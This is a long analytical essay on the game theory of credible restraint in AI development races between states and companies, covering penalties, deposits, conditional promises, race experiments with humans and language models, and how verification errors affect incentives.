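In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask which of these costs would still work if the sender were about to become overwhelmingly powerful. They focus on the United States, which might acquire powerful AI well before its rivals. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything that matters and keep that position indefinitely. Like Katzke and Futerman, they consider the risk that rivals would attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival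 even if it could, so restraint in their sense doesn't require it to slow its AI development.

The game has three steps. State A, which is either restrained or aggressive, first chooses a concession. State B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B waits, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a war. If A uses its advantage, B loses 20, an aggressive A gains 10 and a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves the advantage unused, both get 0.

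Suppose A's concession is a sunk cost, and B will attack unless A makes it. A restrained A will give up as much as 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will give up as much as 14, because it avoids the same war and then gains 10. An aggressive A will therefore make any concession that a restrained A would make, whereas Kydd's separating condition requires the trustworthy player to be the more willing one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A bears them whether or not it uses its advantage.

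This result assumes that the same gesture harms aggressive and restrained states equally. If an aggressive state valued its lead so highly that a delay harmed it more than three and a half times as much as a restrained state, there would be some delays that only a restrained state would accept. Accepting a delay may therefore be better evidence of restraint than giving up money.

Tied hands work differently, because A is penalized only if it uses its advantage against B. With a penalty of 6, an aggressive A makes the promise, breaks it and still gains 4. With a penalty of 12, it would lose 2 by breaking the promise, so it holds back. B can't tell which type it is facing but doesn't need to, because both types make the promise and keep it. The promise binds an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. The same condition applies to a reducible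 cost, since losing a deposit of 12 is equivalent to a penalty of 12.

In this game, a binding promise also reveals A's type only in the odd case where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than win an advantage and leave it unused. With these numbers, leaving the advantage unused would have to lower its payoff by at least 4, perhaps because it feared B would catch up, and the penalty would have to be at least 14.

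### Removing the option

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure, which makes the forbidden act impossible or nearly so. A developer might, for example, install chips with built-in limits on what anyone can train or run on them, though Patell and Guest note that this technology may take several more years. If foreclosure worked, outsiders would not need to impose a penalty or judge anyone's motives.

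Outsiders would need to be sure that a limit built into a model worked. Developers can't yet reliably make a model refuse forbidden requests. Outsiders would also have to check the models they knew about and confirm that there were no others, which might mean tracking large numbers of chips. Even a limited model could help invent a weapon that works without the model, or build a successor without the limits. A limit that nobody can remove is also dangerous, because people may need to correct a mistake in the model.

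### Power shift and type shift

The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gain when a country is tempted to break it, which may be years after the two sides agree on the penalty. By then, powerful AI could have made the gain much larger and the penalty much less painful, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but they might have little leverage left. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest think some damage to reputation would remain, but probably not enough to make the promise believable.

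The type-shift problem is that motives can change. A new government may replace a restrained one, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In the game above, suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks A may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. B loses 4 if it attacks now and 20 if it waits and A turns aggressive, so it should wait only if it puts the chance of that at 20% or less. In general, the limit is B's loss from war divided by its loss if it waits and A turns aggressive.

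Patell and Guest's appendix presents type shift as a way for tied hands to fail, but a penalty of 12 would stop an aggressive successor just as it would stop an aggressive state today. Type shift matters when reassurance depends on who is in charge, or when a new leader sees a larger gain than the penalty was meant to outweigh.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Both problems are worst if B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest reply that real governments are much less certain, and that concessions only have to keep a rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

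With the same numbers, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will use a decisive advantage against it. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would get it if so, and an 80% chance that A would then use it. The combined chance is 24%, so B attacks. If concessions reduce the chance that A would use the advantage from 80% to 60%, the combined chance falls to 18% and B waits, even though it still thinks A would probably use the advantage if it had it. If B were certain that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, concessions would have to reduce the chance that A would use it to 20%.

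The commitment may not have to last forever either, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weak measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more control over first strikes, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave.

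Their reply is persuasive while powerful AI remains uncertain, but less so as AI improves. If B's first two estimates rose to 80% and 90%, concessions would have to lower the chance that A would use its advantage to below 28%. A would therefore have to give its rivals stronger reassurance as it approached the power that makes reassuring them difficult.

### What carries over to companies

The argument has four main premises, and they apply to companies to different degrees.

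One premise is that B attacks if it doesn't trust A, which ends A's chance of winning. But a customer that refuses to buy leaves the developer free to race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing is worth 2 more than holding back if the rival races, and 1 more if the rival holds back. Suppose an outside party offers trust worth 1.5 as soon as a developer signs a promise to hold back, with a penalty of 3 for breaking it. If the developer expects its rival to race, signing and keeping the promise is worth 1.5 more than holding back without any trust, signing and breaking it is worth 0.5 more, and refusing to sign and racing is worth 2 more, so the developer refuses. If it expects its rival to hold back, the differences are 1.5, −0.5 and 1, so it signs and keeps the promise.

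For companies, a binding promise can also be informative, because a developer that refuses to sign shows that it values racing more than the trust. This requires a large penalty for breaking the promise. With a penalty of only 1, a developer that expected its rival to race would get 2.5 by signing and breaking the promise. An outside party that gives its trust in advance therefore needs a penalty larger than both the gain from racing and the value of that trust.

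Patell and Guest also assume that an aggressive actor gains at least as much as a restrained one from looking harmless. This holds for companies when trust brings them capital, chips or permits that they can use to race. Investors may also offset the financial loss from a concession. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI. One day's price change can't show why the shares rose, but if investors reward such announcements, a company that prefers racing has a reason to make one too.

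The premise that a winner can ignore those who would punish it is much weaker for companies, at least for now. A court can order a company to pay, and the company will still need electricity, chips and investors next year. If Amodei is right that the leading American developers are only months apart, breaking a promise gives a company a short lead, not permanent dominance. Employees can also resign and explain why, although those who own shares may profit from racing. These pressures would matter much less if one company pulled so far ahead that it could do without customers or new capital.

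The remaining premise, that motives can change, applies fully to companies. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a new owner may have different plans. But companies have a remedy that states mostly lack. A contract or a law binds a company no matter who runs it, and courts outside the company's control enforce it.

### Deposits, published promises and laws

Patell and Guest identify three problems with putting a state's assets in escrow, where a neutral third party holds them until the state has done what it agreed to do. A powerful state might take its assets back by force, which is less of a worry with a company. The other two problems also apply to companies. For example, once a developer gets its deposit back, the deposit no longer deters it from racing. Patell and Guest suggest using an asset that the owner can keep using while somebody else controls it, such as AI chips in another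 jurisdiction that would seize them after a breach. A developer could similarly rent its computing power from an operator that had agreed to cut it off if it broke its commitment.

The other difficulty is the size of the deposit. If racing would bring a developer $5 billion, the deposit has to be at least that large, even if every breach is discovered. At an interest rate of 5%, a developer that kept its promise would also lose up to $250 million a year, unless the deposit earned interest. The largest companies could probably afford this, since Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, but a smaller developer might not be able to. The forfeited money shouldn't go to whoever judges the breach, because the judge would then profit from finding one.

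A published promise to pause is easier to make, but also much easier to escape. Under its framework, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has minimised a risk sufficiently, and it can change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document after finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. A rewrite can make rules stricter, so this wasn't in itself a broken promise. But a penalty for breaking a rule has little force if the developer can change the rule first. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic has also revised its promise to pause. A developer could bind itself more tightly by promising that no weaker rule would take effect for a year, or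 by writing the promise into contracts with its customers.

A developer can't waive the penalty for breaking a legal duty. The duty also binds competitors in the same country, so a developer that obeys has less to fear from them. According to UA.News, Amodei argues that only law can secure widespread compliance. But a fine is a form of tied hands, and it can be too small. A developer that expects to gain $5 billion by racing may treat a maximum fine of $1 billion as a business expense. A power to block a model is closer to foreclosure, because it takes away the gain itself. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Including training matters because a company that can't release a model may still use it to speed up its own research.

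A later government can repeal a law or stop enforcing it, and the law doesn't bind developers abroad. A developer that calls for a law also gives up very little until the law passes, so its support is mainly weak evidence of its motives.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers often say that they can't hold back alone. One answer is a promise that lapses if rivals don't match it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism.

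A binding version of such a clause could give rivals a strong reason to hold back, even though the clause can look like a mere excuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A promises unconditionally to hold back, B still races, because B gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. Suppose A must hold back as long as B does, but may race if B races. If A responds at once, B gets only 2 by racing, so it does better to hold back. A's threat to race is believable, since A would get 2 by racing in response and 0 by holding back alone. A also has to make its promise to hold back believable, because it could get 5 by racing while B held back. A deposit or a legal duty could secure that promise.

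A also has to respond quickly. If B can race alone for a share x of the period before A responds, it gets 5x + 2(1 − x) on average, which is more than 4 if x is greater than two thirds. A slow response therefore gives B a reason to race again. If B could gain a permanent lead, even a short delay would be dangerous.

OpenAI's clause differs from this ideal in ways that help the public but may weaken the pressure on rivals. OpenAI promises to keep safeguards "at a level more protective" even after an adjustment. If such a limited response left B with more than 4, B would race anyway. And because OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust, a rival can't be sure that it will respond at all. The clause could also be too easy to trigger. If any careless developer can release everyone else from their promises, the least cautious company sets the standard for the whole industry. A better clause would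 count only rivals close enough to threaten the developer's position, and would let the developer relax its limits no further than those rivals had relaxed theirs.

Any clause of this kind requires developers to know what their rivals are doing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described the company as making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress and agreement on how much monitoring must improve before developers cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

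OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own progress. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify those figures, because they come from the company's internal code, and that Pachocki accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Two developers with matching promises could therefore each conclude in good faith that the other had broken its promise first.

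## How competition raises the price of restraint

Even a developer that knows exactly what its rivals are doing will hold back only if it can afford to. For a company with no competitors, restraint would take staff and computing time and delay sales. A company with a close rival could also lose the market, so an outside party that wants restraint has to make up for both kinds of loss.

### A running example

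The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers compete for a prize, B, worth 100, such as the profit from being first to sell a much better AI system. If both hold back or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises by d = 0.2 to 70%, and its rival's falls to 30%. Restraint also has a direct cost, c, of 5. Without any trust, the average payoffs are as follows, with the developer's own payoff first:

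| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 45, 45 | 25, 70 |
| Developer races | 70, 25 | 50, 50 |

Racing is worth 25 more to a developer than holding back, whatever its rival does. This difference is the race pressure. The better chance of winning (d times B) accounts for 20 of it, and avoiding the direct cost of holding back accounts for the other 5.

Now suppose an outside party's trust is worth V to a developer, and its checks are perfect. They fail every developer that is racing (a detection rate, q, of 1) and no developer that is holding back (a false-alarm rate, f, of 0), so only restrained developers receive V. Against a restrained rival, holding back is worth 45 + V and racing 70. Against a racing rival, holding back is worth 25 + V and racing 50. In both cases restraint pays when

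V ≥ dB + c = 25.

The trust has to be worth at least 25, a quarter of the prize, although the direct cost of restraint is only 5. This minimum rises to 45 if the prize doubles or if racing adds 0.4 to the chance of winning instead of 0.2, and to 85 if both change. Doubling the direct cost raises it only to 30. An outside party that paid for all of a developer's safety work would therefore reduce the minimum only from 25 to 20. It would achieve much more if it could make a lead less decisive.

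When developers are close together, d is probably high, because a delay of several weeks could decide who comes first. Restraint also becomes harder to buy as the prize grows, because a contract that was large enough last year may be too small once investors expect a bigger market.

These developers each get 50 if both race and 45 if both hold back, so they would rather both race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both would have gained from an agreement to hold back. Here such an agreement would benefit only the public, by preventing harm that isn't included in the table, so any reason to hold back has to come from outside the game.

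### When developers have to share the trust

So far, each developer could earn V without reducing what was left for the other. This is realistic for a licence, since a regulator can license any number of companies. But a government may have only one large contract to award, and a chip supplier has a limited stock of its newest hardware.

Suppose two trusted developers have to share V equally, and V is 40. The payoffs become:

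| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 65, 65 | 65, 70 |
| Developer races | 70, 65 | 50, 50 |

A developer now does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If the rival races, the developer gets 50 by racing too and 65 by holding back, because it then has all the trust to itself. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 70 by racing and only 65 by holding back too, because the two would then split the trust.

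A developer whose rival races still needs V to be at least 25 to hold back. If its rival holds back, it needs V/2 to be at least 25, so V must be at least 50. Both developers race when V is below 25, only one holds back when V is between 25 and 50, and both hold back when V is above 50. If three developers each needed 25, the outside party would have to offer 75.

At V = 40, the developer that races does better than the one that holds back, so each would like the other to hold back. If they have to choose simultaneously and can't agree on who will hold back, the game also has an equilibrium in which each does so with 75% probability. Both then hold back 56% of the time, only one does 38% of the time, and neither does 6%.

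An outside party might try to break this deadlock by promising all its trust to whichever developer concedes first. This can persuade one developer, but the other gets 45 by holding back without trust and 70 by racing, so it races however large V is. If V is above 45, being the only trusted developer is better than being the only racer, so both will try to concede first. The one that concedes second will then go back to racing.

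The outside party gains rather little from its trust in that case. With one developer holding back, the chance that the winner is a company that raced falls from 100% to 70%. If the outside party has 50 to offer, it would do better to reserve 25 for each developer and say so beforehand.

Permission to sell is easier to use because only the winner needs it. Suppose a regulator can delay a racing winner's product long enough to destroy a share k of the prize. A developer that races alone then gets 70(1 − k), compared with 45 from mutual restraint, so racing alone stops being more profitable once k reaches about 36%. If its rival is racing too, the developer gets 50(1 − k) by racing and 25 by holding back, so k has to be at least 50% for racing not to pay more. Between 36% and 50%, the developers are in an assurance game, where each does better by holding back only if the other does too.

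### Why short races favour unsafe play

Developers repeatedly choose how much care to take during a race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built an early model of such a race in *To regulate or not*. The model is abstract and predates the present contest between AI companies, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have used its rules in experiments.

In the model, two developers each need to complete W steps. Each round, a developer plays either safe, which completes one step and costs 1, or unsafe, which completes s steps and costs nothing. In most of the examples, s is 1.5. The developers also share 4 in sales income each round from what they have built so far, and the faster one gets more. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, B, of 10,000, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability, p, of a setback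 that destroys everything it has earned. The model can also include a chance that outsiders discover unsafe play, in which case the developer loses its sales income for that round. Users don't choose whether to trust anyone in this model, but they do in later models.

An unsafe developer always beats one that plays safe throughout, because it needs only two thirds as many rounds. This advantage matters more when the prize is large relative to the income from sales along the way. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the 4 from sales. In a race of a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, so sales are nearly all that matters.

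With a 60% chance of a setback and no discovery, the model gives these average payoffs per round:

| | 100 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 51 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 61 | 0.97 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 31 | 0.80 |

The short race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma and the long race an assurance game.

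Han and colleagues also considered a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Copying works well in a long race, because the developer loses sales in only one round before it responds. In a short race, however, the rival's first unsafe move gives it a lead that the copier never closes, and the leader takes the whole prize. Even for a long race, the payoffs overstate how well copying does, because they include no setback for a copier facing an unsafe rival, on the grounds that it loses the race, although it has played unsafe in every round but one.

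The limits for a short race are simple if sales are small enough to ignore. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Mutual safety is better for them when

p > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% when s is 1.5. But a developer may not know what its rival will do. If it thinks safe and unsafe play are equally likely, it should play safe only when

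p > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the pair would be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads in simulations where developers copy whoever is doing well. Having more rivals makes this worse. With five developers the upper limit rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others.

Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, unsafe play is best for everyone and regulating it would do harm. They count only what the developers earn. They tried a version in which a setback also hurts the rival developer, but they didn't include harm to people outside the race, so a regulator can't use the model to decide how much risk to accept.

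In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters which developers compete with each other. They simulated populations of about 1,000 developers, each competing only with its neighbours in a network. Unsafe play became much less common when a few developers had far more competitors than the rest, but a regular grid made almost no difference. The reduction offers little reassurance about frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with each other, much as in the original model.

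### Rewards that change a developer's speed

If speed decides a short race, an outside party could try to change the developers' speed directly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival or help a safe one. In practice, a company might report an unsafe rival's misconduct or refuse to collaborate with it, and might share staff and knowledge with a careful rival.

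A penalty that slows unsafe rivals can make safety prevail throughout the range from 33% to 78%, provided that the prize is large and the penalty halts the race. The safe developer stops too, because it gives up as much speed as it takes from its rival. Unlike rewards, penalties can also hold back useful work where the risk is low.

The developers in that model have to police each other, whereas an outside party could reward a careful developer without slowing itself down. Suppose, in the running example, that trusted developers get early access to chips, which raises their chance of winning against an untrusted rival by 25 percentage points. If both developers hold back, both get the chips, the advantages cancel, and each still has a payoff of 45. If one switches to racing, it gains 20 points from racing but loses 25 because only its rival now has the chips. Its chance of winning falls to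 45%, so racing is also worth 45 and it gains nothing by switching. If the rival is already racing, a developer that holds back has a 55% chance of winning. After the cost of 5, that is worth 50, the same as if it raced too.

An advantage of 0.25, worth 25 in prize money, can therefore restrain both developers, whereas a shared contract had to be worth 50. Neither developer gains from the chips when both have them, but each would lose a good deal by being the only one without them. But chips also help a developer race, so the outside party would have to be able to take them back quickly.

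### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under race pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 of the 340 people who completed the experiment.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earned points in each round:

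| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The average length was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

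Unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything it had earned, including the prize. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Losers always kept their points from the rounds. After each round, players could see both sides' choices, points, progress and accumulated risk.

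The cap makes a large difference to players who always make the same choice. Their average earnings in points would be:

| Risk cap | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. At 60%, a player choosing between these two strategies should play safe if it thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to do so. At 90%, it should play safe if it thinks the rival is at least 3% likely to do so.

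Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play unsafe less often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants played unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

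The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing how people behaved under the other two. Unsafe play was higher under the 10% cap, at 64%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once they controlled for the players' characteristics. It may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of participants under the 10% cap were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap.

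The higher cap may have changed so little partly because players didn't have to be consistently unsafe to win. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap against a rival that always plays safe, a player that makes one unsafe move finishes half a step ahead, wins the prize, and faces only a 10% risk of a setback. It earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if it plays safe throughout. To deter that move, an outside party would have to offer the player trust worth more than 40 points and withdraw it after a single unsafe move. If the player lost trust only in proportion to how often it played unsafe, one well-timed unsafe move would still leave it better off on average.

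### How players reacted to their rivals

When the preregistered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices from the second round on. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, a rival's unsafe move was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If that player would otherwise have played unsafe half the time, this would be an increase to about 65%.

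The points for each round don't explain this reaction. An unsafe move earned 1.4 more points than a safe one whatever the rival did, just as racing is always worth 25 more in the running example. Players may have wanted to catch up, to retaliate, or to protect themselves against a rival they now expected to be unsafe. If AI developers react the same way, one company's lapse would make the others harder to keep restrained, and an offer of trust that was large enough before the lapse might be too small afterward.

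The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being a step further ahead was associated with less unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). For a player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time, being one step behind corresponds to playing unsafe about 57% of the time. This result is barely significant at the 5% level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate has the opposite sign, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

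The evidence that players react to a rival's move is stronger, but the estimated size of the reaction depends on the method. In an analysis with a separate starting tendency for each pair of players, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Both players' choices also depend on everything that has happened in the race so far, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients are associations, not the causal effect of one move on the next.

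No outside party offered the players trust, paid them for safe play or threatened to withdraw anything. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a rival under race pressure, but not whether conditional trust would have made them hold back. The players also risked only their own earnings of a few pounds, while a careless AI developer may put many other people at risk. Developers could be more careful than the players because they have more at stake, or less careful because others bear much of the harm.

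### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They first repeated the analysis of the human data and obtained 0.606 for the effect of a rival's unsafe move and −0.295 for the effect of being ahead. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't a second test of the effects, because the data come from the same participants.

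They then checked whether a model could follow the game at all. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and scored its answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Finding the points for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
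| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen could repeat the rules almost perfectly but still made mistakes about who was ahead and what an action was worth. It answered 52% of all questions correctly when it had to do the arithmetic itself and 76% when the researchers showed it a correct calculation. Such a model can produce a plausible series of safe and unsafe moves without understanding the race. However, Pham and colleagues gave this test only to Qwen, and larger models may do much better.

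Seven other models played two-player races, with records from 60 players for each model. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafely 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was closest to the human rate of 56%.

The averages for people and GPT-5.4-nano nearly match, but their behaviour differs. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. An outside party would therefore learn very little about how people respond to a rival's lapse by studying GPT-5.4-nano.

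The cap on risk also affected some models far more than it affected people. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the cap was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its behavior was closer to theory than people's was. In a simulation where higher-earning strategies spread, the predicted rate of unsafe play was 99% at the lowest cap, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily as they added competitors. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. This is only a weak test of the earlier prediction that more rivals make unsafe play more likely, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. They also ran only ten races for each combination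 of model, risk cap and number of players.

Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks had a much larger effect, raising the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played. The results of a simulated race between AI companies may therefore depend more on how the researcher described the executives than on how real executives would respond to a competitor.

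## How errors in verification change the incentive to hold back

In the running example, trust worth 25 was enough to make a developer hold back, but only because the outside party never misjudged who was racing. Real checks will miss some developers that race and fail some that don't. A developer that might lose the outside party's trust even if it holds back has less reason to do so.

### Adding errors to the running example

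Race pressure is still dB + c = 25, and every trusted developer again receives the full value V. A developer that holds back now passes the check with probability 1 − f, and one that races passes with probability 1 − q. Against a restrained rival, holding back is worth 45 + (1 − f)V on average and racing is worth 70 + (1 − q)V. Against a racing rival, the two are worth 25 + (1 − f)V and 50 + (1 − q)V. In both cases restraint pays when

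(q − f)V ≥ dB + c = 25.

The incentive to hold back therefore depends on how much racing raises a developer's chance of failing verification, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Detection rate (q) | False-alarm rate (f) | Gap | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 31 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.2 | 125 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | No amount is enough |

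If a check catches 70% of developers who race and wrongly fails 20% of those who hold back, trust must be worth twice as much to make developers hold back as it would with a perfect check. If those rates are 50% and 30%, trust must be worth more than the prize the developers are racing for.

Cutting false alarms by ten percentage points strengthens a developer's incentive to hold back exactly as much as catching ten points more of the racers, but the two improvements are not equally useful to an outside party deciding whom to rely on. Suppose one check fails every racer and half of the restrained developers, while a gentler one fails half of the racers and no restrained developers. Both have a gap of 0.5, so under either check trust must be worth 50 to make holding back worthwhile. If half of all developers are holding back, passing the harsher check proves restraint, while passing the gentler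 one raises the probability of restraint only to 67%. The regulator with a 95% threshold could therefore rely on developers that pass the harsher check but not on those that pass the gentler one.

### Why failing more developers may not help

An outside party that worries about missing racers may be tempted to make its standard stricter. Suppose evaluators score each developer's safety record and fail any score below a line. Moving the line up catches more racers, but it also fails more developers that are holding back. With invented rates, the result could look like this:

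| Standard | q | f | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 5% | 71 |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Strict | 85% | 35% | 50 |
| Very strict | 95% | 60% | 71 |

Going from the moderate standard to the strict one raises both q and f by 15 points, which leaves the incentive to hold back unchanged. The very strict standard catches nearly every racer, but a careful developer will probably fail it too, so it gives developers no more reason to hold back than the lenient standard does. Failing developers arbitrarily is even worse. If a verifier using the moderate standard also failed one in five of the developers it would otherwise pass, q would rise to 76%, f to 36%, and the trust needed to 62.5.

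Better evidence helps. Suppose three independent checks each have the moderate standard's error rates, and the verifier fails a developer only when at least two of the checks do. The detection rate rises to 78% and the false-alarm rate falls to 10%, so trust worth 37 is enough. But if all three checks rely on the same logs supplied by the company, they may all make the same mistakes, and the second and third would then add nothing.

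### What outsiders can check in 2026

Most research on verifying restraint in AI concerns agreements between governments, although many of the methods would also work on a single company. Hardware is the easiest thing to observe. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, along with power, cooling and coordination, and so leaves evidence before the model is finished. An agreement could require data centres to produce logs of their chip use. Chips might also provide cryptographic proof of what they had done without revealing training details.

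*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets three goals: locating AI computing hardware, confirming that known hardware isn't being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. The third goal matters because a good test result is worthless if the developer tested a different model from the one it is using.

Several verification methods come from nuclear inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras that reveal any tampering, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and checks on the design of new data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors can also ask whether a declared use is plausible. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. Employees can report problems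 that hardware checks miss, so protecting those who do can also raise the detection rate.

It is much harder to be sure that nothing has been hidden. A state might build a secret cluster, or a developer might split one training run among several companies or countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over many small clusters makes inspections for hidden sites less useful. Whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records, which track chips from one owner to the next, could still work.

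Algorithmic progress can make even an accurate measurement misleading. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a developer can stay below an agreed limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without more training, by reasoning for longer when people use them. A limit on training therefore has to change as the technology does.

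False alarms are also likely. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work, so an unusual pattern of use could be innocent, and the company that says it is running weather simulations might be telling the truth. Daley wants governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to test jointly what each verification system can detect, what it reveals and how quickly it warns. Until they do, any values of q and f for AI are largely guesses.

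Compute use is also only a rough measure of restraint. A developer can keep every training run within a limit while skipping the safety tests it promised, and a slower developer may use more compute because its methods are inefficient. Evaluators working inside a company, with the access Anthropic has promised, could see more of its conduct, but they could still misjudge whether its safety work was adequate.

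### When a check reveals too much

Letting inspectors see more is the obvious way to reduce errors, but governments often refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. In the paper's model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. The first state can allow monitoring, which makes cheating more likely to be detected. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

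Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating at once, and the other side could respond just as it would have without an agreement.

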